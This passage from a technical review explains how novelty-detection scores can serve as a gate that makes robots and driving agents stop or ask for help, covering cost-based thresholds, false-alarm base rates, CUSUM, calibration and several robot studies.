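If a bad action costs 50 times as much as a question, the agent should ask whenever the probability exceeds 2%.

Agents also make mistakes on familiar inputs. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. Let r(x) be its expected loss if x is familiar, π the share of unfamiliar inputs, and p and q the densities of the familiar and unfamiliar sources. If asking always costs c, the classifier should decline when

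$$r(x) + (L-c)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} > c$$

When r(x) = 0, this reduces to the first rule. Because the terms are added, an input that is both slightly unfamiliar and hard to classify can justify a question even if neither property would on its own.

The person who answers can also be wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) works through the case of a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task. The correct repair carries a penalty of 1, trying a wrong one first adds 10, and asking a question adds 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. The robot should ask if its own diagnosis is right less than 59% of the time. This limit would be 70% if the person were always right. With the original, fallible person, raising the penalty for a question to 6 lowers the limit to 24%. Six vision-language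 models did not follow this rule. They asked about equally often when the penalty for a question changed fourfold, and their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy.

### Why a novelty score is not a probability

The cost rule requires π and q, and neither can be estimated from familiar data. For images, a likelihood ratio is too extreme to serve as an estimate of q/p. In the earlier example with a file compressor, the grey image scored +0.54 bits per dimension and the house number −0.51. Over 3,072 dimensions, these scores are ratios of about 2^1660 and 2^−1570. With any realistic π, they would imply that the grey image is certainly unfamiliar and the house number certainly familiar, although both are unfamiliar.

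With known unfamiliar data, an engineer can estimate the probability from the score s itself:

$$P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid s) = \frac{\pi f_u(s)}{\pi f_u(s) + (1-\pi) f_f(s)}$$

Here f_f and f_u are the densities of the score for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The result is valid only for the kinds of novelty used to estimate f_u. Operating logs can give a rough value for π. If a reviewer finds no unfamiliar input in 3,000 independent steps, the 95% upper limit on π is about one in 1,000.

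Without unfamiliar data, the engineer can only limit false alarms, which leaves the detection rate uncontrolled. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, point to a standard benchmark with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. At thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images, detectors miss between 32% and 91% of unfamiliar ones. (The paper calls these misses "false positives" because it treats familiar inputs as the positive class. Other papers use the same term for false alarms, so it is worth checking before comparing figures.)

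### From AUROC to errors per episode

Suppose familiar and unfamiliar scores both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and their means differ by d. The AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an AUROC of 0.95 means d = 2.33. The threshold for 1% false alarms is also 2.33 standard deviations above the familiar mean. This places it at the unfamiliar mean, so the gate detects 50% of unfamiliar inputs.

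Suppose an episode has 200 steps with independent scores. The chance of at least one false stop is then 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. Keeping that chance to 5% per episode requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.026% per step, which raises the threshold to 3.47 and lowers detection to about 13% per step. The table repeats the calculation for other AUROCs. The last column applies when one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar.

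| AUROC | Detection, 1% false alarms per step | Detection, 5% false alarms per episode | Share of alarms that are real, 1% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 13% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 43% | 8% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 81% | 9% |

The conversion used here depends on the assumption of equal spread. In the earlier calculation for single house numbers, the typicality test had an AUROC of 0.88, from which the conversion would predict 25% detection at 1% false alarms, but the test detected only 9%. An engineer who has the scores should therefore calculate the error rates directly from them.

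### Rare novelty

The share of alarms that are real, shown in the table's last column, stays below 10% even for an almost perfect detector. In a million steps, 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 500 of them. The other 999,000 inputs produce 9,990 false alarms, so about 5% of alarms are real. Catching all 1,000 unfamiliar inputs would raise that share to only 9%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more. At the stricter threshold, a third of alarms are real, although the gate then misses 87% of unfamiliar inputs.

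Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false-alarm rates of around one in 100, and very few reached one in 1,000.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured the effect on software agents. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. When its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks, and attacks made up 2% of cases, only 7.6% of its alerts were real, or about one for every 12 false ones. The simple model of two normal distributions with equal spread gives a similar figure, 7.3%. The share of real alerts also depends on which harmless cases are in the test, because several detectors flagged the harder ones more often. For a robot, a false-alarm rate measured in empty corridors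 may not hold in crowded ones.

The cost rule shows whether a threshold is sensible. In the worked example, an input that scores exactly at the 1% threshold has a 1.5% chance of being unfamiliar. (The 5% above is an average that includes much higher scores.) That threshold is best if a bad action is about 68 times as bad as asking a question. At the threshold for 5% false alarms per episode, the chance is 18%, so that threshold is best if a bad action is only about six times as bad. A robot that could injure someone should accept a false-alarm rate above 5% per episode.

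### Correlated steps

Consecutive camera frames look alike, so their scores are not independent. If each score repeats for ten steps, a 200-step episode contains only 20 independent scores, and a false-alarm rate of 1% per step causes a false stop in 18% of episodes instead of 87%. The average is still two flagged steps per episode, but they come in runs.

The engineer can therefore use a lower threshold, which raises detection per step from 13% to 32% while still holding false stops to 5% of episodes. But if the gate misses an input at one step, it misses it at all ten. With independent scores, the gate would have ten separate chances to notice a lasting change and would catch it 74% of the time.

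Real correlation lies between these extremes, but the engineer doesn't need to model it. The engineer can instead record the highest score in each held-out episode and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these maxima. Unlike the typicality test's bootstrap threshold, this threshold controls false stops per episode no matter how the steps depend on one another.

### Pooling scores over time

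If the unfamiliar condition lasts, the gate can combine evidence from several steps. The classical method is the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM:

$$\Lambda_n = \max\left(0,\ \Lambda_{n-1} + \log\frac{q(x_n)}{p(x_n)}\right)$$

The gate stops the agent when Λ reaches a threshold h. Familiar inputs tend to pull the sum back to zero, so old evidence fades. For independent inputs, *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the standard results. CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average number of steps γ between false alarms, and for large γ this delay is approximately

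$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln\gamma}{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that each unfamiliar input adds KL(q‖p) nats of evidence on average, and that the rule stops the agent once the evidence reaches ln γ nats, where γ is the average number of steps between false alarms. In the worked example, each unfamiliar step adds d²/2 = 2.7 nats. A false-stop rate of 5% per 200 steps means about 3,900 steps between false alarms, so the rule needs 8.3 nats, or about three unfamiliar steps. A gate that judges each step separately has a 13% chance of detecting each unfamiliar step, so it takes eight steps on average.

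Bounds in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) imply that the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with h, while the delay in detecting persistent novelty grows roughly in proportion to h. But CUSUM needs the ratio q/p, which again requires an assumption about the unfamiliar source. For the two normal distributions, the logarithm of the ratio is d(s − d/2), so the engineer has to guess d, the amount by which novelty will shift the score.

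A moving average requires no such guess. The worked example averages five independent steps and uses the same strict threshold of 3.47, measured in standard deviations of the average. It detects the change 96% of the time once all five steps are unfamiliar, but only 36% of the time after three. Averaging also lowers the chance of detecting a single unfamiliar frame from 13% to less than 1%, so it is a poor choice for a hazard that appears briefly.

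*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) measured this trade-off on simulated agents. Its detector scores how well learned models predict each change of state from the agent's action. For moderately severe faults, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and the detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) also found that a short window greatly reduced false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Adding up scores since the start of the episode worked less well. It detected failures late, mostly because failed attempts last longer and so collect higher totals.

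### Calibrating on the agent's own episodes

An agent's actions determine what it sees next, so the threshold should be set on held-out episodes run by the deployed controller. Footage from a human driver may show different places, speeds and camera angles. For each controller, Mittag and colleagues used 30 clean episodes to fit the detector, 20 to learn how scores normally change during an episode, 20 to set the threshold and 20 for testing.

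The second of these sets matters because scores can drift even when nothing is wrong. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) found that one detector separated late steps from early ones in fault-free episodes of a simulated lunar lander, with an AUROC of 0.812. Comparing each score with the normal range for its time step corrects for drift, and in the later study it shortened the average delay by about 16 steps. This suits tasks with a fixed course, such as a landing, but not a robot that roams a building all day, because it has no comparable time steps.

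The number of calibration episodes limits the threshold's precision. With 19 episodes, setting the threshold at the highest of the 19 maxima gives a false-stop rate of 5% on average, but there is a 14% chance that the true rate exceeds 10%. With 200 episodes and the threshold at the 191st lowest maximum, that chance is below 1%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which calibrates on a few tens of demonstrations, therefore describes its nominal false-alarm level as only indicative. Conformal prediction, a common way to set thresholds on robots, doesn't remove this variation between calibration sets.

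Setting the threshold at the highest score of any held-out step is riskier, because one odd step can raise it permanently. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the detector with the best AUROC, 0.874, used this rule and took an average of 272 of the 334 remaining steps to raise an alarm. Another detector, with an AUROC of 0.839 and a percentile threshold, took 49. In the later study, which used different tasks, the first detector had a threshold at the 95th percentile of clean steps and took only 12.5 steps to raise an alarm. However, that threshold flagged about 5% of clean steps. Independent random alarms at that rate would take 19 steps on average, so much of the apparent speed could come from false alarms.

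The engineer should also decide whether to flag only high scores or both tails before seeing the test results, because choosing the better tail afterwards would make even a useless score look better than chance. Splitting a 1% false-alarm rate between two tails lowers detection in the worked example from 50% to 40%. That loss is reasonable for raw likelihood, because simple and complex inputs shift it in opposite directions.

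The same applies to every other setting. Römer and colleagues chose window lengths between 1 and 50 and the type of threshold by performance across their five test environments, so their results are probably somewhat optimistic for a new task. Mittag and colleagues fixed their 20-step window beforehand and chose the severity of each fault without looking at any detector's scores. The kinds of novelty used for tuning should not appear in the final test, as with the settings of a background model.

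### When to recalibrate

A new controller, a different route or a changed camera can shift the scores of ordinary episodes, and so can the gate itself if people often take over and leave the robot in unusual positions. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, saw this on real robot arms that folded towels and cleaned up spills. When the setting changed but the thresholds did not, most of their detectors flagged many successful attempts, at times nearly all of them. Calibrating on successful attempts in each new setting helped, but many of those attempts were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some perhaps deserved an alarm. Recalibration makes the gate treat the new conditions as normal, so the engineer should first confirm that the agent handles them well.

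Yamada and colleagues update the threshold continuously, using human labels. A person checks every input the gate flags and a random share of those it lets through. The random checks are needed to estimate how many unfamiliar inputs the gate misses. The method guarantees a limit on misses only while the source of unfamiliar inputs stays the same. By the paper's formula, guaranteeing that misses stay below 5% with 95% confidence also takes more than 10,000 unfamiliar inputs. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the agent would need over ten million steps to encounter that many.

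## Testing the gate on robots and driving agents

Image benchmarks measure how well a novelty score tells two datasets apart. On a robot, the alarm has to sound before something goes wrong, without interrupting too much work that would have gone well. Robot studies therefore usually label whole runs as successes or failures. An alarm counts as correct if the run fails and false if it succeeds, whether or not the scene was unfamiliar. In most of these studies, the researchers only record when the alarm would have sounded and let the run continue.

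### Disagreement about driving plans

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, went further and used the alarm to decide when to ask an expert driver for help. They trained cars in CARLA, a driving simulator, on demonstrations by its built-in autopilot in one town. They tested them on road features that the town lacked, such as roundabouts, hills and turns at odd angles.

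Their method uses an ensemble of density models to score plans rather than the input. Model k gives the density q_k(y | x) of a plan y, which is a sequence of future positions, in the scene x that the car's laser scanner observes. A high density means that the autopilot would plausibly drive this way in this scene. This avoids much of the trouble with image likelihoods, because a plan is a fairly short list of numbers and because the density of the scene never enters the score, so an empty or smooth scene does not score higher for being easy to predict.

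The car chooses the plan whose worst score across the ensemble is highest, with an extra term for ending near the goal:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y\left[\min_k \log q_k(y\mid x) + \log p(\text{goal}\mid y)\right]$$

Suppose three models give these log-likelihoods to three plans that all end equally near the goal:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst case | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
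| Sharp left | 9 | −5 | 2 | 2 | −5 | 33 |
| Straight on | −9 | 7 | −1 | −1 | −9 | 43 |
| Gentle curve | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

Planning with model 1 alone gives a sharp left turn, and planning with model 2 alone gives a straight path. Averaging the models' scores also gives the left turn. The worst-case rule picks the gentle curve, which no model scores highest but none scores badly.

The alarm is the variance of log q_k(y* | x) across the models. Unlike WAIC, it leaves out the mean. It also depends only on the chosen plan, so in the example it stays silent although the models disagree strongly about the other two plans. That is reasonable for driving, but the alarm therefore doesn't directly measure whether the scene is unfamiliar. If all the models give the chosen plan a similarly low likelihood, the variance is small and the car drives on. A lower limit on the worst-case likelihood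 would cover this case.

The table shows the percentage of test drives that reached the destination without an infraction, for each way of choosing the plan. The single model is a deep imitative model, an earlier method, and "best case" replaces the minimum with a maximum.

| Road | Single model | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-angled turns | 74 | 69 | 84 | 87 |
| Hills | 70 | 75 | 98 | 88 |
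| Roundabouts | 20 | 6 | 38 | 42 |
| Busy town | 47 | 51 | 65 | 63 |

The worst-case rule helps most at roundabouts, where it doubles the success rate. The optimistic rule almost always fails there. The standard errors are large, though, and the gain on odd-angled turns is smaller than its uncertainty. A 42% success rate is poor for a car, so a car that chooses plans cautiously still needs an alarm.

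To test the alarm, Filos and colleagues collected, for each method, 50 scenes that led to a crash and recorded the score four seconds before impact, about the time an unprepared driver needs to react. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning sign, but the single model's negative log-likelihood was not, perhaps because the planner searches for a high-likelihood plan and usually finds one, even in an unfamiliar scene. The researchers computed each score on its own method's crashes, so the two results do not come from the same scenes.

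In the adaptive version, when a car's variance exceeds a threshold, it receives a plan from the autopilot, follows it, and adds it to the training data to update the models. On the tasks where the original method did worst, the success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. This is evidence that a density-based alarm can be used to decide when to request help. But the experiment didn't compare the alarm with requests made at random moments, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the alarm and how much from the extra demonstrations. The engineers set the threshold for a target share of missed crashes, which is easy in a simulator but unacceptable on a road. Filos and colleagues also warn that updating the models this way can make them lose earlier skills.

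Choosing from a library of 64 fixed plans was 20 times faster than having the planner search for a new one. It worked just as well on familiar roads but was no use on unfamiliar ones, which testing only on familiar roads would not have revealed.

### A flow likelihood and its one-step shortcut

The FAIL-Detect framework of Xu and colleagues computes density-based scores for a robot arm's observations. Each observation consists of image features and the robot's own state, with between 274 and 6,732 values depending on the task. A flow-matching model learns the density of these observations from successful demonstrations, and the framework derives two scores from it. The lopO score is the full log-likelihood, while logpZO is meant to use only the noise vector.

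In this flow, time 0 is the observation O, time 1 is noise, and f is the velocity. To compute lopO, a solver follows the whole path from O to its noise vector and adds the volume term accumulated along the way to the latent term. The novelty score logpZO is

$$\left\|\,O + f(O,0)\,\right\|^2$$

It leaves out the volume term, which Xu and colleagues consider hard to estimate in high dimensions. It also replaces the whole path to the noise vector with a single step, which makes it a different kind of score.

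During training, the network receives points on the line between an observation O and a randomly drawn noise vector, and learns to predict the noise minus the observation. At time 0 the point is the observation itself, which contains no information about the noise. Since the noise averages zero, the best possible prediction is −O, which makes the score exactly zero. For example, if a single reading follows a standard normal distribution, the full path leaves a reading of 3 unchanged, so its squared length is 9 and it looks unusual. A perfect network's single step moves it to 0, so it looks as familiar as any other reading.

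For familiar observations, the vector is approximately Gaussian only at the end of the full path, though Xu and colleagues describe the one-step vector this way too. In practice, logpZO measures how badly the network reproduces the observation with its sign reversed. This error is small where the network had training examples and tends to be larger elsewhere. The method is similar to random network distillation, in which one network learns to imitate a second, fixed random network on familiar inputs and the imitation error is the novelty score. Comparing lopO with logpZO therefore can't show the effect of dropping the volume term. Showing that would require a third score, the squared length of the vector at the end of the full path.

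The shortcut, logpZO, did well as a practical detector. Xu and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a rod, with and without a camera that shifts upwards by 10 centimetres during the run. They compared detectors on two accuracy measures, which gave 16 comparisons for policies trained with flow matching. The caption of their main chart lists 9 first places for logpZO, but the text lists 10. Two of its rivals share another six, so lopO can have won at most one. On two real tasks, folding a towel and wiping up a spill, logpZO came first in 7 of 12 comparisons.

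With the best score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs passed, so guessing gives 50%. These averages are optimistic, because an engineer would have to pick one score before knowing which works best.

The score takes about 0.04 seconds to compute at each step, compared with 1.45 seconds for a competing method that samples 256 action sequences. Its alarms often coincide with a visible mishap, such as the nut slipping out of the gripper. This helps with diagnosis, but stopping the robot then is too late to prevent the drop. Xu and colleagues also found that the learned scores sometimes depend more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper is open, than on the camera images.

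### Harmless novelty

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, June 2026) compared logpZO and random network distillation with an ensemble score. The robots use large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a sequence of movements. Like the driving ensemble, the new score measures disagreement about what to do, not about how probable the input is.

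These policies generate movements by flow matching, so computing likelihoods would be slow. The researchers prove that the divergence between two such models can be found from their velocities u₁ and u₂ alone, where time now runs from noise at 0 to movements at 1:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\,\mathbb{E}\left\|u_1(x_s) - u_2(x_s)\right\|^2 ds$$

The average is over points x_s on the first model's paths. For example, if both models predict bell curves of width 1 for the gripper's position, with centres 2 apart, the integral gives the correct divergence of 2 nats. In practice, the robot's policy generates its movements as usual, and a second trained copy of the network computes the velocity at a few of the same points. The disagreement between the two networks' velocities, called velocity-field disagreement (VFD), is the novelty score.

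For each task, the alarm threshold is the 90th percentile of the highest scores in 10 to 20 successful runs under ordinary conditions. The table gives the percentage of successful test runs that each detector correctly passed.

| Test | VFD | logpZO | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, ordinary conditions | 89 | 87 | 86 |
| LIBERO-Plus, changed conditions | 66 | 37 | 35 |
| Real robot, new background objects | 87 | 49 | 40 |
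| Average | 81 | 58 | 54 |

Push-T is a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, and LIBERO-Plus changes things like the lighting, camera or layout in simulated household tasks. The observation detectors do about as well as VFD when nothing has changed, but fall behind when the scene is new and the robot can still handle it. When the lighting changed, for example, the robot still completed 60% of its tasks, but logpZO flagged 73% of those successful runs.

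In these false alarms, the detector correctly picked up a real change in lighting, so the density estimate did not fail. Every LIBERO-Plus test run had a changed scene, so the published rates also show how well each score detects the change itself. Across successful and failed runs together, logpZO flagged roughly 82% of the changed runs and VFD roughly 64%. logpZO, the observation score, is therefore the better novelty detector, although VFD is better at detecting failures, with a balanced accuracy of 79% compared with 68%.

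Push-T shows the opposite mismatch. The policy failed 80% of the time even though conditions hadn't changed. Because there was no novelty to detect, logpZO had a balanced accuracy of only 53%, and random network distillation 50%. VFD reached 64% but caught only 38% of the failures.

To tell these cases apart, an engineer needs two labels for each run: whether the conditions had changed, and whether the agent succeeded.

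| Conditions and detector | Run succeeds | Run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, alarm | Error of the score or threshold | Useful alarm, though not for novelty |
| Familiar, no alarm | Correct | Nothing novel to detect |
| Changed, alarm | Right about the novelty, but an unnecessary stop | Correct and useful |
| Changed, no alarm | Missed novelty without harm | Missed novelty with harm |

A better density model can help reduce false alarms on familiar runs and missed alarms on changed ones. It cannot remove unnecessary stops for changes the agent handles well, and may add to them.

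Whether those stops are acceptable depends on how bad a missed failure is. On the real robot, 85 of 152 test runs succeeded. VFD flagged about 11 of the successful runs and missed 40% of the failures, or about 27. The published averages imply that logpZO flagged about 43 successful runs but missed only around 5 failures. VFD therefore makes about 32 fewer unnecessary stops but misses about 22 more failures. If a missed failure is more than about one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary stop, logpZO is the better gate, even though it is rated less accurate. It also raised its alarms earlier. On LIBERO-Plus, its average correct alarm came after 13% of the length of the longest run, compared with 32% for VFD.

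VFD with two models made each decision on the real robot take 1.5 times as long. Using four models raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78% but made each decision take 2.5 times as long. A faster version adds random noise to the policy's own weights instead of using a second trained model. It reached 68% balanced accuracy and slowed decisions by 17%.

Römer and colleagues did not use these alarms to stop the robot, but they did use the same score to choose which demonstrations to request before deployment. They compared this with requesting demonstrations at random, a comparison missing from the driving experiment. On a set of long simulated tasks, one policy's success rate over the last three rounds of training was 66% with VFD and 53% with random requests. On the real robot, the final rates were 47% and 39%, but with only 30 test runs per round, some of that difference could be due to chance.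 Disagreement can evidently identify useful demonstrations to request, at least before deployment.

### Requiring two warnings

Another way to reduce unnecessary stops is to require a second sign of trouble. FIPER (Römer et al., 2025) raises an alarm only if the observation is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain. It measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation. To measure uncertainty, it samples many action sequences, sorts the predicted gripper positions into a grid, and computes the entropy of this distribution, which is low if the samples concentrate in a few cells. Variance would be misleading here because if a robot could equally well pick up either of two blocks, its sampled actions have high variance even when those for each block are nearly identical.

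The table compares balanced accuracy on five tasks. The first three are simulated. In the last two, real robots bend a rope into a pretzel shape and push a chair under a table.

| Task | logpZO | Observation novelty | Action entropy | Both required (FIPER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Push-T | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
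| Pretzel | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Adding observation novelty to action entropy made almost no difference on the three simulated tasks, which had hundreds of test runs each. The gain in the average comes from the two real tasks, which had 20 runs each. About half of the pretzel runs succeeded, so a single run changes the share of successful runs correctly passed by about 10 percentage points. The evidence that a robot needs both signals is therefore weaker than the averages suggest.

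Requiring both signals works better than accepting either one. FIPER, which requires both, caught 91% of failures and passed 65% of successful runs at its most sensitive threshold. An alarm that sounds when either score is high needs a stricter threshold to be usable, and it then caught 93% of failures but passed only 43% of successful runs. The drawback of requiring both is that the gate raises no alarm when the policy is confidently wrong in an unfamiliar scene, which density scores were supposed to catch.

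The pretzel task shows a limit on any score computed from camera images. Some test runs began with the rope rotated about its own axis, which changes how it bends. This is not visible in the images until the robot has laid down one end of the rope and it springs back, so even a score based on a perfect density of the observations could not have detected the change earlier.

### Which corrections have a robot test

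These studies test only one of the four families of correction, ensemble disagreement, on an acting agent. Both ensembles model actions, so their success doesn't show that WAIC on camera images would work as a gate. Only the driving study let the alarm change what the agent did. Filos and colleagues mention that a planner could weigh the mean of the log-likelihoods against their variance, as WAIC does for inputs, but their comparison doesn't include such a planner.

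None of the four studies includes a background-model ratio, a score corrected for compressed length, or a two-sided typicality test. Scores based on the length of a noise vector are related to typicality, but logpZO flags only large values, and because it takes a single step, it isn't really a noise-vector score. The evidence for ratios comes mainly from images, bacterial DNA and text, and the evidence for compressed-length corrections comes almost entirely from images. Typicality scores are somewhat closer to a working gate. *SCOPED* separated recordings of different simulated robot tasks, and on brain recordings, a test of the noise vector improved a classifier's accuracy by rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Neither experiment required an agent to keep acting after an alarm.

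The robot studies also provide little evidence about the original fault. They mostly measure density or novelty in features rather than pixels, and none describes a test with a covered lens or a robot facing a blank wall. Good results with a rearranged table or a new towel do not show that a detector would catch inputs simpler than its training data.

### From recorded alarms to a working gate

An engineer can fill these gaps for a particular robot with a modest set of trials:

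1. **Silent runs.** Let the agent work while the gate only records its scores, in both familiar and changed conditions. Include a covered lens and a plain wall. Then count the runs in each cell of the table of conditions and outcomes above.
2. **Useful warning time.** For every failed run, note the last moment at which a stop would have helped, such as just before the gripper lost the object. Count only alarms before that moment as detections.
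3. **Live runs.** Connect the gate, and record completed tasks, damage, the number of questions and the time people spend answering them. Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example in the middle of a roundabout, so the fallback needs testing as much as the score.
4. **Random questions.** Repeat the live runs with a gate that asks equally often but at random moments. Any agent does better with more help, so only the difference between the two gates shows what the novelty score contributes.

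Silent runs alone can make the gate look worse or better than it is, because they don't show what would happen after a stop. Stopping early may prevent a failure that occurred in the recorded run, or it may leave the robot holding a half-folded towel in a position its training never covered.
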